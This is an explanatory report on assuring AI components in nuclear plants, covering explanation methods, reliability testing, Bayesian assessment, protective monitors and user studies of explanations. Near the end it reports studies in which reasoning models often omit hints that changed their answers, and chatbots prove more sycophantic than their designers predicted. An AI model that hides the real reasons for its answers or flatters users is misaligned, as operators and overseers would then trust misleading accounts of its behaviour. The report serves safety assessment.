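Many explanation methods use a simple formula to describe a complicated model near a single input. One of the best known, LIME, changes the input in many ways, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear formula to them, giving most weight to the inputs closest to the original. The limits of this approach appear even in a very small model.

Suppose the model multiplies two inputs, so that *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, and someone asks for an explanation of its output at (1, 1). The output there is 1, and a small increase in either input raises it by about the same amount. The linear explanation is therefore 1 + (*x*₁ − 1) + (*x*₂ − 1), or *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.

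| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Model: *x*₁ · *x*₂ | Explanation: *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.99 | 1 |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 1.44 | 1.4 |
| (1, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| (3, −1) | −3 | 1 |

The explanation is accurate near (1, 1), but at (3, −1) even the sign is wrong. The error is (*x*₁ − 1)(*x*₂ − 1), which is tiny when both inputs are close to 1 and zero when either equals 1. An engineer who checked the explanation by changing one input at a time from (1, 1) would therefore find it exact at any distance, and might wrongly conclude that it also holds when both inputs change.

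Something similar could happen to the weld model. Let *x*₁ be 1 for an ordinary film and −1 for a digital image with inverted brightness, and let *x*₂ be how much darker a line is than the surrounding metal. On ordinary films, the explanation "the darker the line, the higher the crack score" is exactly right. If the site then buys equipment that saves inverted images, darker lines will lower the score. A pixel map of an ordinary film would have been correct, but nobody could have predicted this change from it.

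The linear formula correctly describes the model's behaviour only around (1, 1), whereas anyone who knew that the model multiplies its inputs could predict every output. When a vendor offers explanations as evidence, a licensee should therefore ask how far from the explained inputs anyone has checked them. Experiments have separately examined whether seeing such explanations makes people better at predicting a model.

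### How many successful tests a claim needs

Testing supports predictions in a different way. Recall that a system with a failure rate of *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the testers need enough successes to make such a run unlikely for any worse system:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving this for *n* gives roughly 3 divided by *p*. The exact numbers are as follows.

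| Claim | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fails at most 1 time in 10 (for the weld model, finds at least 90% of cracks) | 29 |
| Fails at most 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| Fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fails at most 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At 99% confidence, the level behind ONR's figures, the tests increase by about half.

The calculation still works with a few failures, but it requires more tests. For the 90% claim, one miss raises the number of tests needed from 29 to 46, and two misses raise it to 61. The classifier that Di Francesco and colleagues tested labelled 62 of 64 cracked welds as cracked, which is enough to support the claim that it finds at least 90% of similar cracks, even if nobody ever learns why it missed the other two.

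The stricter claims quickly become hard to test. Each test film needs a known right answer, and Adelard notes that in most AI applications a person has to supply it. At three minutes a film, labelling 29,956 films would take about 1,500 hours. All of the films would have to show cracked welds, which careful manufacturers rarely produce.

### What the calculation assumes

The tests must be independent. Suppose a contractor reports 3,000 successes, but took 100 films of each of 30 cracked welds. If the model treats all films of the same weld alike, this amounts to 30 tests, which support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 10, when the contractor may have hoped for 1 in 1,000.

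The 2021 review for ONR compared programs that follow pedestrians through video. The most accurate one missed about 24% of individual appearances and lost 22% of the pedestrians for most of their time on screen. If its misses had been random from frame to frame, it would have lost hardly anyone for that long, so it probably missed the same people repeatedly. By the same reasoning, a second film of a weld may add little if the model missed the crack on the first.

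Statisticians can drop the assumption of independence, as the title of *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) suggests. But Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can significantly affect what an assessor may claim.

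The test data must also come from the same population as the inputs the component will receive in service. Developers often split one dataset into training and test parts, and Adelard warns that this cannot expose a defect that both parts share. For example, a model meant to find anomalies in medical X-rays might instead learn to read the hospital's name in the image, because most of the positive examples came from one hospital. It would do well on the test data, which has the same pattern, but fail on X-rays from another hospital.

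In this case, a pixel map that highlighted the hospital's name would show that the test score is a poor guide to the model's performance at other hospitals. An explanation can therefore give good reason to reject a prediction about a model's future behaviour, even when it can't establish one.

Suppose the weld model has passed 2,995 tests on films from the site's old X-ray set. The site then installs a new set, and 5% of its films are faint. The model misses a fifth of the cracks on the faint films, so it now misses at least 1 crack in 100 overall, ten times the rate the licensee claimed. The old tests can't reveal this because they contained no faint films.

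If the engineers know about the faint films, they can test the model on them separately. To keep the overall miss rate within 1 in 1,000, the model may miss at most 2% of the cracks on faint films, even if it misses none elsewhere. To check this, the engineers need to run the model on 149 faint films of cracked welds without a miss. This is much less work than repeating the whole programme, but someone must first notice that the new equipment produces different films and know how common they are.

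Developers sometimes deliberately use data that differ from what the model will meet in service. Adelard suggests that data for a leak detector might contain more leaks than ever occur at the plant, so that the model learns to find all types. If the test data have the same mixture, the overall score does not predict performance in service. The developers should report the results for each type of leak separately and weight them by how often each type occurs at the plant.

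Adelard finds little evidence that models' confidence values match the probability of a correct answer, and advises against relying on them in operation. EASA, by contrast, wants the system to indicate its confidence in each output. The two positions are compatible if somebody has checked the values, for example by confirming that the model was right on about 90% of the films for which it gave a confidence of 90%. But the result of this check also holds only for films like those in the test.

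Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes the likelihood of failures on entirely unfamiliar inputs as very difficult to estimate. It therefore grades the risk of an AI system by how serious a failure would be and how easily others could detect it, and leaves out how often failures occur.

### The limits of proof by testing

Testing alone cannot feasibly show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. A common target for aircraft functions whose failure would be catastrophic is at most one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

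*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software. It also finds that extrapolating from the falling number of faults during development does not solve the problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion about several kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice. Combining them supports stronger claims, but still not strong enough ones.

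*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for automatic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's most demanding level, but elsewhere recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These arguments concern conventional software, but they apply at least as strongly to trained models, whose safety cases depend more on testing. They still allow modest claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that assessors can justify scientifically as "relatively modest", which may be all that a weld model needs if a radiographer and a pressure test check the welds afterwards. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification matters for showing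 that risks are ALARP, and that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. An organisation that only follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

The 95% in these calculations means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass that many tests at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being good enough. To calculate that chance, an assessor needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests, and then uses Bayesian methods to update it with the results.

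A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *k* successes and no failures, the chance that the next *m* demands all succeed is then (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1). After 4,602 successful tests, this chance is 99% for the next 46 demands, 90% for the next 500, 82% for the next 1,000, and about 50% for the next 4,602. A long clean record therefore supports much more confident predictions about the near future than about a period as long as the record.

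The uniform prior contains a great deal of detail that no assessor has evidence for, even though it looks neutral. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is not certain of a claim about a probability of failure. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but has said nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, that 1% is the chance that the system always fails, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as about 1 in 100.

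Even a few successful tests would rule out a system that always fails. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such results with an assessor's limited beliefs. Salako and Muhammad ask the assessor only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of a few ranges. They then search all the priors consistent with these answers for the one that gives the worst prediction.

To measure how much the choice of prior matters, researchers divided the possible failure rates into three ranges and gave each range the same probability as the uniform prior does. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 successful tests were enough to support any of three claims about future demands. Under the worst prior consistent with those three probabilities, the same claims needed about 39,000 to 52,000 successful tests. The roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from details that the uniform prior assumes without evidence.

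For the claim about the next 46 demands, a single failure raises the total number of tests required to 9,229 under the uniform prior, and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative ones. If the assessor states beliefs about only two ranges, no number of successes will be enough after one failure. Salako and Muhammad defend this seemingly extreme result as honest, because the assessor has offered no evidence that rules out a very unreliable system.

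When testers find a fault in conventional software, developers usually correct it and restart the count of successful tests. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the correction changed nothing. Even that assumption may be too optimistic for a trained model, because retraining can introduce new errors. The licensee should probably repeat the tests and also treat the old failure as evidence about how the contractor develops its models.

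The 2021 review for ONR recommended conservative Bayesian inference for AI and praised its "absolute conservatism". Salako and Muhammad rightly describe the conservatism as relative, because the worst prior for one claim is usually not the worst for another. A licensee therefore can't choose one cautious prior and reuse it for every claim.

The method also needs evidence for its prior. For conventional software, this might be a careful development process, analysis of the code, or long use elsewhere. Much of that evidence is weak for a trained model, for the reasons Adelard gives. The review for ONR mentions one promising substitute. Engineers first use mathematical proof to check that small changes to an input don't change a neural network's output, then add data from successful operation. Understanding the network would then directly reduce the number of tests needed. But Salako and Muhammad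 acknowledge that the prior strongly influences the result when very high reliability is required, so the safety case would depend mostly on whether others accept the prior.

### Whether interpretability research can narrow the gap

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network computes internally. If they could show that a model multiplies its inputs, engineers would have the kind of explanation Hempel described, which covers new inputs as well as old ones. They would no longer depend on a linear formula that fails at (3, −1).

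*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how one of Anthropic's language models names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal step that represents Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin, as their account predicted. This is stronger evidence than a pixel map, because they changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But by their own estimate, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

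*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) identifies internal variables that cause a language model's answers in several tasks, and uses them to forecast whether an answer will be correct. On inputs unlike the original ones, these forecasts were better than forecasts from features with no known causal role. Such forecasts are close to what a licensee needs, although the tasks were much simpler and better defined than recognising a crack.

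A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. Adelard asks whether the "chain of thought" that some models produce before answering shows the rationale for a decision or merely makes the process easier to trace. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and examining the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An engineer who relied on the written reasoning would often have missed the hint's influence, and so would have had no reason to expect a different answer without it.

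In March 2026 Adelard said that explainability for complex models was at an early stage, but thought significant developments were possible if designers made it an objective from the start. Designing for explainability may be more realistic for nuclear plants than for chatbots, because a model that estimates water flow from a few sensors can be far smaller than a language model.

Even a convincing account of how a network works would need testing. Engineers could use it to forecast the model's output on new films, run the model, and count the errors. If 299 forecasts in a row were right, they could claim with 95% confidence that the account gives wrong forecasts for at most 1 in 100 such films. The account's main advantage over testing the model alone would be that it helps engineers choose the films. Engineers who knew that the score depends on both darkness and polarity would include inverted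 images in the test before the site bought the new equipment.

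## Limiting how much of the component must be understood

If nobody can predict a trained model's behaviour well enough, engineers can design the plant so that its safety depends on other parts they do understand. For example, if a simple temperature switch will start cooling a tank before it overheats, the licensee needs to know a great deal about the switch and much less about the model that normally controls the cooling.

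### Assuming that the component fails

The most cautious version of this approach gives the AI component no credit for safety. ONR and the Environment Agency describe it in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* (November 2023). In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposal together before it is deployed. The participants did not think they could make a numerical reliability claim for an AI component, and felt that such numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have significant consequences, the two regulators therefore advise users to set the component's probability of failure to 1. They consider this reasonably cautious until there are ways to assess the uncertainty in AI.

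This is a finding from a pilot, not a formal regulatory position, although ONR (2026) says lessons from the pilot informed its later trial of AI for analysing images. The finding also fits ONR's policy of requiring explainability in proportion to the safety claim, because the licensee makes no claim for a component it assumes will fail.

The assumption of failure is deliberately pessimistic, since a few dozen successful tests can support a modest claim about a failure rate, as the weld classifier showed. But a licensee that makes this assumption doesn't have to show that its tests were independent or that its test data were representative.

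One of the two sandbox proposals was for a robot that would handle highly radioactive material inside a sealed box. The participants concluded that the main engineering change would be to replace the usual glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty robot arm could exert. To justify this design, engineers need to know how hard the arm can push and how much force the wall can take, but not why the AI might drive the arm into the wall.

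### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A model adjusts a valve to keep a tank of hot radioactive liquid cool while using as little water as possible. About once every ten years, a pump fault reduces the flow, and the model should open the valve further. If it doesn't, a separate temperature switch opens an emergency water supply. The switch and its supply fail once in 1,000 demands.

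If the licensee assumes that the model always fails, every pump fault becomes a demand on the emergency supply:

0.1 faults a year × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year

The tank therefore overheats about once in 10,000 years. If the licensee could show that the model deals with nine faults in ten, the figure would improve to once in 100,000 years. If the licensee needs that improvement but can't show this, it has to get a better emergency supply or add another layer of protection.

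Setting the model's failure probability to 1 covers a model that never helps, but it doesn't account for new demands the model causes, for example by closing the valve when nothing is wrong. If this happened once a month, the emergency supply would face 12 extra demands a year and the tank would overheat about once in 83 years. Someone would probably switch the model off after the first few extra demands, but the safety case should require this.

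### When one fault defeats both layers

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the emergency supply's failures are independent of whatever caused the demand. Suppose that the model and the switch both use the same thermometer, and that about once in 100 years it sticks at a low reading without anyone noticing in time. The model then reduces the cooling because the liquid appears to be cold, and the emergency supply stays shut for the same reason. Each of these faults overheats the tank:

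0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 a year

The tank now overheats about once in 99 years, roughly 100 times as often as in the original calculation. Better training might not help, because the model responded correctly to the reading it received. Assuming that the model always fails doesn't reveal the problem either, because the original calculation still treats the switch as independent.

If the switch has its own thermometer, the stuck thermometer causes an extra demand on the switch only once in 100 years. This adds 0.00001 overheatings a year, so the tank overheats about once in 9,000 years. The licensee should also look for less obvious connections, such as a shared power supply or a technician who calibrates both thermometers with the same faulty instrument.

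Several AI models can share a weakness too. ONR and the Environment Agency mention voting systems, such as one in which any two of four models can trigger an action. If each model misses 1 fault in 10 and the misses are independent, the vote fails only when at least three models miss the same fault, which happens about once in 270 faults. But if all four learned from data with the same gap, they may miss the same faults, and the vote would then be no better than a single model. A licensee therefore shouldn't claim the 1 in 270 figure just because it has four models. Adelard notes that training each model on a different part of the data may provide some variety, but that errors in the data or the requirements may call for more diverse systems.

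### Three types of monitor

A monitor is a separate device or program that checks an AI component and can intervene. Adelard describes three types:

- Environment monitors check that the inputs and surroundings stay within the range in which the component is known to be safe.
- Health monitors look for signs of uncertainty or stress inside the component.
- Behaviour monitors check that the outputs stay within fixed limits.

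Behaviour monitors are usually the easiest to justify when the output is simple. Engineers can use the heat that the liquid gives off to calculate the minimum flow the tank needs, and a monitor can stop the valve from closing so far that the flow falls below it. A mechanical stop on the valve would do the same job without software. If every remaining position is safe, nobody has to decide whether the model chose the right one.

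Environment monitors are simple for a quantity such as water temperature but much harder for images. Adelard gives the example of a model that works only in certain lighting. Current technology may not be able to determine from an image whether the lighting is suitable. The licensee could install extra lamps to make unsuitable images less likely, and a light meter, which engineers understand, to detect unsuitable lighting. The sandbox participants also thought it would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise a failed camera or lamp, and recommended protection that doesn't use AI.

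Out-of-distribution detectors, a more ambitious kind of environment monitor, are meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data. One method measures how far a new film's internal values in the network are from those of the training films. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors at present. All the methods assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data in service, and some reduce the model's accuracy. Adelard recommends making models more robust to unfamiliar inputs and using the hazard analysis to examine the consequences when models fail on them.

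Detectors are also hard to test. Engineers can measure how many faint or inverted films a detector catches because they already know about such films, but this doesn't show how well it would catch a problem nobody has thought of. A detector may still be worth having as an extra check if its false alarms are manageable, but the licensee shouldn't depend on it.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

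Many health monitors use the model's confidence in its output. A classifier that displays "crack, 88%" appears to be giving the chance that the weld is cracked, but the number usually comes from a formula that converts the model's internal scores into percentages. With two labels, whose scores are *a* and *b*, the confidence in the first label is

e*ᵃ* / (e*ᵃ* + e*ᵇ*)

If the score is 2 for "crack" and 0 for "sound", the formula gives 88%. If the developers double all the scores before applying the formula, the model will label every film as before and make the same mistakes, but it will display 98% for this film. The two percentages can't both be the chance that the label is right.

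The percentages also have to add up to 100% across the model's labels. If someone gives the model a holiday photograph by mistake, it will still divide 100% between "crack" and "sound", and may give one of them a high value.

Developers can calculate confidence in other ways, such as training the model to produce a separate confidence value or testing whether its output stays the same when the input changes slightly. But a model can be consistently wrong, and the value almost always depends on the same component it is supposed to check. Adelard therefore advises against using these values in reliability calculations too.

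A high confidence score is a poor reason to leave out the radiographer unless someone has checked the scores against test results. Even without that check, a low score can be a good reason to send a film to a radiographer.

### Where the model may operate

Adelard compares three sets of conditions to decide when monitors should intervene. In the safe region, the system cannot cause harm. In the effective region, tests and specifications show that the AI system works well. The operational envelope covers the conditions expected in normal use and should lie inside both of the other regions.

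Suppose the liquid in the tank is safe below 60 °C. Tests showed that the model works well with liquid at 20–50 °C and cooling water at 5–20 °C. The licensee plans to run the tank at 30–45 °C, with cooling water in the tested range.

| Conditions | Safe? | Effective? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid at 40 °C, water at 15 °C | Yes | Yes | The model controls the valve |
| Liquid at 48 °C, water at 15 °C | Yes | Yes, but outside the operating envelope | The model may bring the temperature back down without help |
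| Liquid at 40 °C, water at 26 °C in a heatwave | Yes | No | A monitor disconnects the model and opens the valve fully |
| Liquid at 57 °C, water at 15 °C | Only just | No | The switch opens the emergency supply |

The switch has to act before the liquid reaches 60 °C. If the liquid can warm by at most 1.5 °C a minute with the valve in the worst possible position, and the emergency water takes two minutes to have an effect, the switch must act at 57 °C or below. This calculation depends on the plant and works for any model.

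The effective region is harder to establish, because a trained model's output can vary irregularly between tested inputs. The model might work at 40 °C and 42 °C but fail at 41 °C. The licensee can therefore be more confident about the edge of the safe region than the edge of the effective region, and should rely on the edge of the safe region for protection.

The system also needs a safe alternative for when the monitor disconnects the model. ONR and the Environment Agency want the system to go into a safe state automatically and give the operator enough time to make an informed decision. For the tank, the safe state is full cooling, which wastes water. But if the AI does something that no conventional system can do, there may be no automatic backup, and Adelard expects a person will probably have to take over. Bounding is then much less attractive, because the safety case depends on how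 well that person copes.

### Autonomy, consequences and detectability

The more an AI system can do without a person's approval, the harder it is to list everything that might go wrong. Adelard defines four levels of autonomy and assigns a relative risk to each in its route map.

| Level | What the AI system does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information that operators use in their decisions | Low |
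| Advice | Suggests actions, which operators must actively accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within a limited scope, such as moving one valve, while an operator can intervene | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight | High |

With full autonomy, engineers usually can't tell in advance whether a planned sequence is safe. Adelard thinks a monitor could then react only after the plant had entered an unsafe state, and recommends developing assurance techniques for the other levels of autonomy first.

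Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. Adelard acknowledges that a system that only provides information can be very risky if it misleads operators about a critical decision. It therefore also grades systems by how their failures would affect the plant's safety functions and whether anyone would notice those failures. Detectability is an addition to the grid that the British, American and Canadian regulators published in 2024.

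| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures are detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failures are undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure counts as detectable if conventional monitors would easily catch it or a person would find it obvious. An undetectable failure would probably go unnoticed until it starts to impair other parts of the plant. The grades are relative, and Adelard designed them for systems that help control a plant, so they don't show whether a particular risk is acceptable.

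The table shows what engineers can achieve without changing the model. An effective monitor makes failures detectable, and an independent protection system reduces their effect. Adding both can move a use from high risk to low. But the licensee can't claim either improvement by calling a monitor "independent" when it uses the same thermometer as the model, or by assuming that an operator will notice a believable mistake.

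### Objections to relying on limits

One objection is that tight limits remove the reason for using AI. Adelard points out that one of AI's main benefits is that it can handle untested inputs, and a licensee loses this benefit if it allows only tested ones. Limits on the output can have the same effect. Adelard adds that even a random number generator would be safe if every permitted output were safe. A licensee still has to show that the model is better than a conventional alternative.

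How much this objection matters depends on how the component is used. In the heat-balance example from the American rules, the plant limited the network's correction to 1.5 percentage points of power. If the flow meter is wrong by less than that, the limit doesn't make the network less useful. The objection is also weak where conventional tools can check each result before anyone uses it. An AI system that proposes pump designs could be wrong most of the time and still be valuable if engineers can reliably identify a good design. The objection is much stronger where the model is supposed to respond to rare and unfamiliar events, because these are the conditions the limits are most likely to exclude.

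Another objection is that a wrong answer can look normal. Suppose a model recommends inspecting a pump in 18 months when it needs attention in 6. The sensor readings are ordinary, the model's confidence is high, and 18 months is within the permitted range. Nothing triggers a monitor, and people may not notice the error until the pump fails.

The licensee could cap the interval at the longest one that is safe for any pump of that type, but then the model could only recommend earlier inspections. The licensee could also install a separate vibration alarm, or ask an engineer to review each recommendation, although people don't always catch a model's errors. If none of these measures is sufficient, the licensee would have to use the testing methods described earlier to show that the model is accurate enough.

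False alarms are a third difficulty, even for a model with no safety function. Adelard warns that frequent failures or false positives can stress operators and other plant systems. Suppose the model for the tank can also shut down the process that feeds it. Real faults occur once in ten years, but the model gives a false alarm once a month. Even if the model detects every real fault, only 1 alarm in 121 is genuine. If each unplanned shutdown has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident elsewhere, 12 a year add 0.00012 accidents a year, more than the 0.0001 the licensee calculated for the tank.

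The licensee could let the model raise an alarm without shutting anything down, but operators who see 120 false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them. It may be better to raise the score at which the model gives an alarm. The model will then miss more real faults and be less useful as an early warning, but the tank will have the same protection as before because the safety case already assumes that the model misses every fault.

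### What the licensee must still understand

A licensee that bounds an AI component can leave much of the network unexplained, but it still needs to understand the following:

- Every output that the component can produce. This is simple for one valve. Adelard thinks it is unlikely to be possible for systems with significant autonomy. For a system that summarises plant data, the outputs also include summaries that omit something critical.
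- How the plant responds to each output, including combinations. Two valve positions may each be safe alone but dangerous together.
- How often the component could call on the protection system, and what will stop it from doing so repeatedly.
- What the component shares with its monitors and protection, including sensors, power, data and maintenance.
- What happens after a monitor intervenes, and whether the operator has enough time and information to take over.
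- How well the component performs in ordinary use. The protection may make a poor model safe, but a model that is usually wrong gives the licensee no reason to accept the added complexity.

Most of this is knowledge about the plant, which the licensee's engineers are more likely to have than the model's vendor. It also lasts longer than knowledge about a particular model. If the vendor retrains the tank model, the licensee must retest it, but the minimum flow and the 57 °C setting remain valid as long as the tank and its equipment stay the same.

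## Whether explanations help people predict and correct a system

When a wrong output looks normal, a monitor may not react to it, and the licensee then depends on a person to notice. Explanations are supposed to help. Researchers have tested whether they help people predict a model's outputs and whether they help people notice errors. Explanations sometimes improve predictions, usually modestly, but there is much less evidence that they help people catch errors.

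### Predicting what a model will output

A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its output on a new input. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people some of a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and ask them to predict others. These tests are easy to design badly. An explanation of the test case itself may reveal the model's output. If the model is nearly always right, people can score well by working out the right answer and ignoring the model.

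Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid both problems. They asked 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again.

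LIME, the linear method described earlier, raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points from an average of 71%. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, LIME added only 1 point. A method that compares each case with a typical example added about 10 points when students predicted the effect of editing an input. The other results were unclear. The researchers made 20 comparisons, so on average one would have looked significant even if no method worked.

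The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict how much the explanations helped with edited inputs. A licensee therefore can't judge a vendor's explanations by asking operators whether they like them.

In this design, people may improve simply because they see the same examples twice. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared separate groups instead. It tested six kinds of pixel map, similar to the one for the weld film, with 1,150 online workers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new images, without any map. One group trained with maps that had nothing to do with the model, in case any picture at all made people pay more attention. The table gives last-round accuracy for SmoothGrad, the only kind of map that reliably helped on two of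 the three tasks.

| Task | No map | SmoothGrad map | Unrelated map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a model that relied on the background | 63% | 78% | 61% |
| Two plant families, from their leaves | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Kit fox or red fox, with a model that was wrong on half the images | 59% | 61% | 49% |

None of the six kinds of map reliably helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which part of an image affected the score, but not what about that part mattered. If a map highlights a patch of snow, people can tell that the model relies on the background, but if it highlights an ear, they can't tell whether the shape, size or colour made the difference. Across the three tasks, the maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two kinds of image looked more alike.

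This is discouraging for the weld model, because a crack and a harmless scratch can look very similar, and a map might highlight the dark line in both. Maps seem better suited to exposing crude mistakes, such as the X-ray model's learned habit of reading the hospital's name.

A written explanation might work better because it can state what mattered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

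The researchers describe the result as a measurable gain, but the rise in confidence seems more important for safety, because confident people have less reason to check. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the related question. Some volunteers gave up a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer.

The main difficulty in predicting a model may be working out its rule rather than applying it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants predicted an algorithm better when they had a more accurate idea of its objective. 61% of participants had a largely or completely correct idea for algorithms that met the researchers' criteria for being easy to grasp, compared with fewer than 1% for the others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that people who predicted a chatbot's traits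 from the instructions they had written for it overestimated desirable traits and underestimated how sycophantic it would be. An engineer who has spent months specifying a model might be similarly optimistic.

These experiments are weak evidence about radiographers or reactor operators. The online workers in the pixel-map study spent 5 to 8 minutes on the task, whereas a radiographer might use the same model every day for years and already knows what a crack looks like. That knowledge might make explanations more useful or redundant. The experiments do show that a licensee can't assume an explanation will help and has to test it with its own staff.

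### Why people who can predict a model still miss its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the formula, and others saw only its result. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

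Participants who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the price the model would give. But they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices closer to the American average.

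Predicting a model's output and catching its errors require different knowledge. Call the apartment's details *x*, the model's price *f*(*x*) and the true value *y*. To predict the model, a person needs to know *f*. To catch an error, the person has to notice that *f*(*x*) is far from *y*, which requires an independent estimate of *y*. Someone who knows the formula perfectly can calculate the absurd price of the three-bathroom apartment and still not ask whether anyone would pay it. Similarly, a radiographer who knows that dark lines raise the crack score can predict that the model will flag a dark scratch, but must be able to tell a scratch from a crack to recognise the mistake.

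This explains why seeing the formula might not help, but not why it did harm. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and two further experiments support this. When participants estimated all the prices before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between participants who saw the formula and those who didn't essentially disappeared.

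A plant could easily copy both remedies. The radiographer could record a verdict before seeing the model's, as in the low-claim arrangement described earlier. An out-of-distribution detector could flag unusual inputs, but it would miss some. The researchers did not have this problem because they knew in advance which apartments were unusual.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 trials in which 27 participants saw an AI prediction and then an explanation. When the AI was wrong, participants were right in about 34% of trials, both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly after the explanation, from about 65% to 62%. The sample is small, and the confidence interval leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction, but the result does not support the hope that explanations are especially helpful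 when the AI is wrong.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among people who had been right and received a text explanation, 73.3% of those with no experience of AI switched to the AI's wrong answer, compared with 36.9% of those with experience. But experience didn't protect people in general, since experienced participants switched to the wrong answer 59.0% of the time when the explanation was a bar chart.

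People also ignored good advice. Only about half of the participants who had been wrong switched when the AI was right. Training that only teaches people to be suspicious of AI could therefore reduce errors from following bad advice but increase errors from ignoring good advice.

Trained operators should be better than most of these participants at judging the right answer independently, which matters most for catching errors. But they work with many more displays, sometimes under great time pressure, so extra detail could easily be more distracting in a control room than in an online survey.

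### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which makes them attractive for summarising plant data or advising on a procedure. An operator who reads such an explanation will probably assume that it gives the model's actual reasons. That assumption is doubtful, because in the hint experiments described earlier, reasoning models often did not mention a hint that had changed their answer.

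Later results suggest that how often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A vendor who tested only harmful hints could therefore report an excellent score for a model that almost never acknowledges helpful ones.

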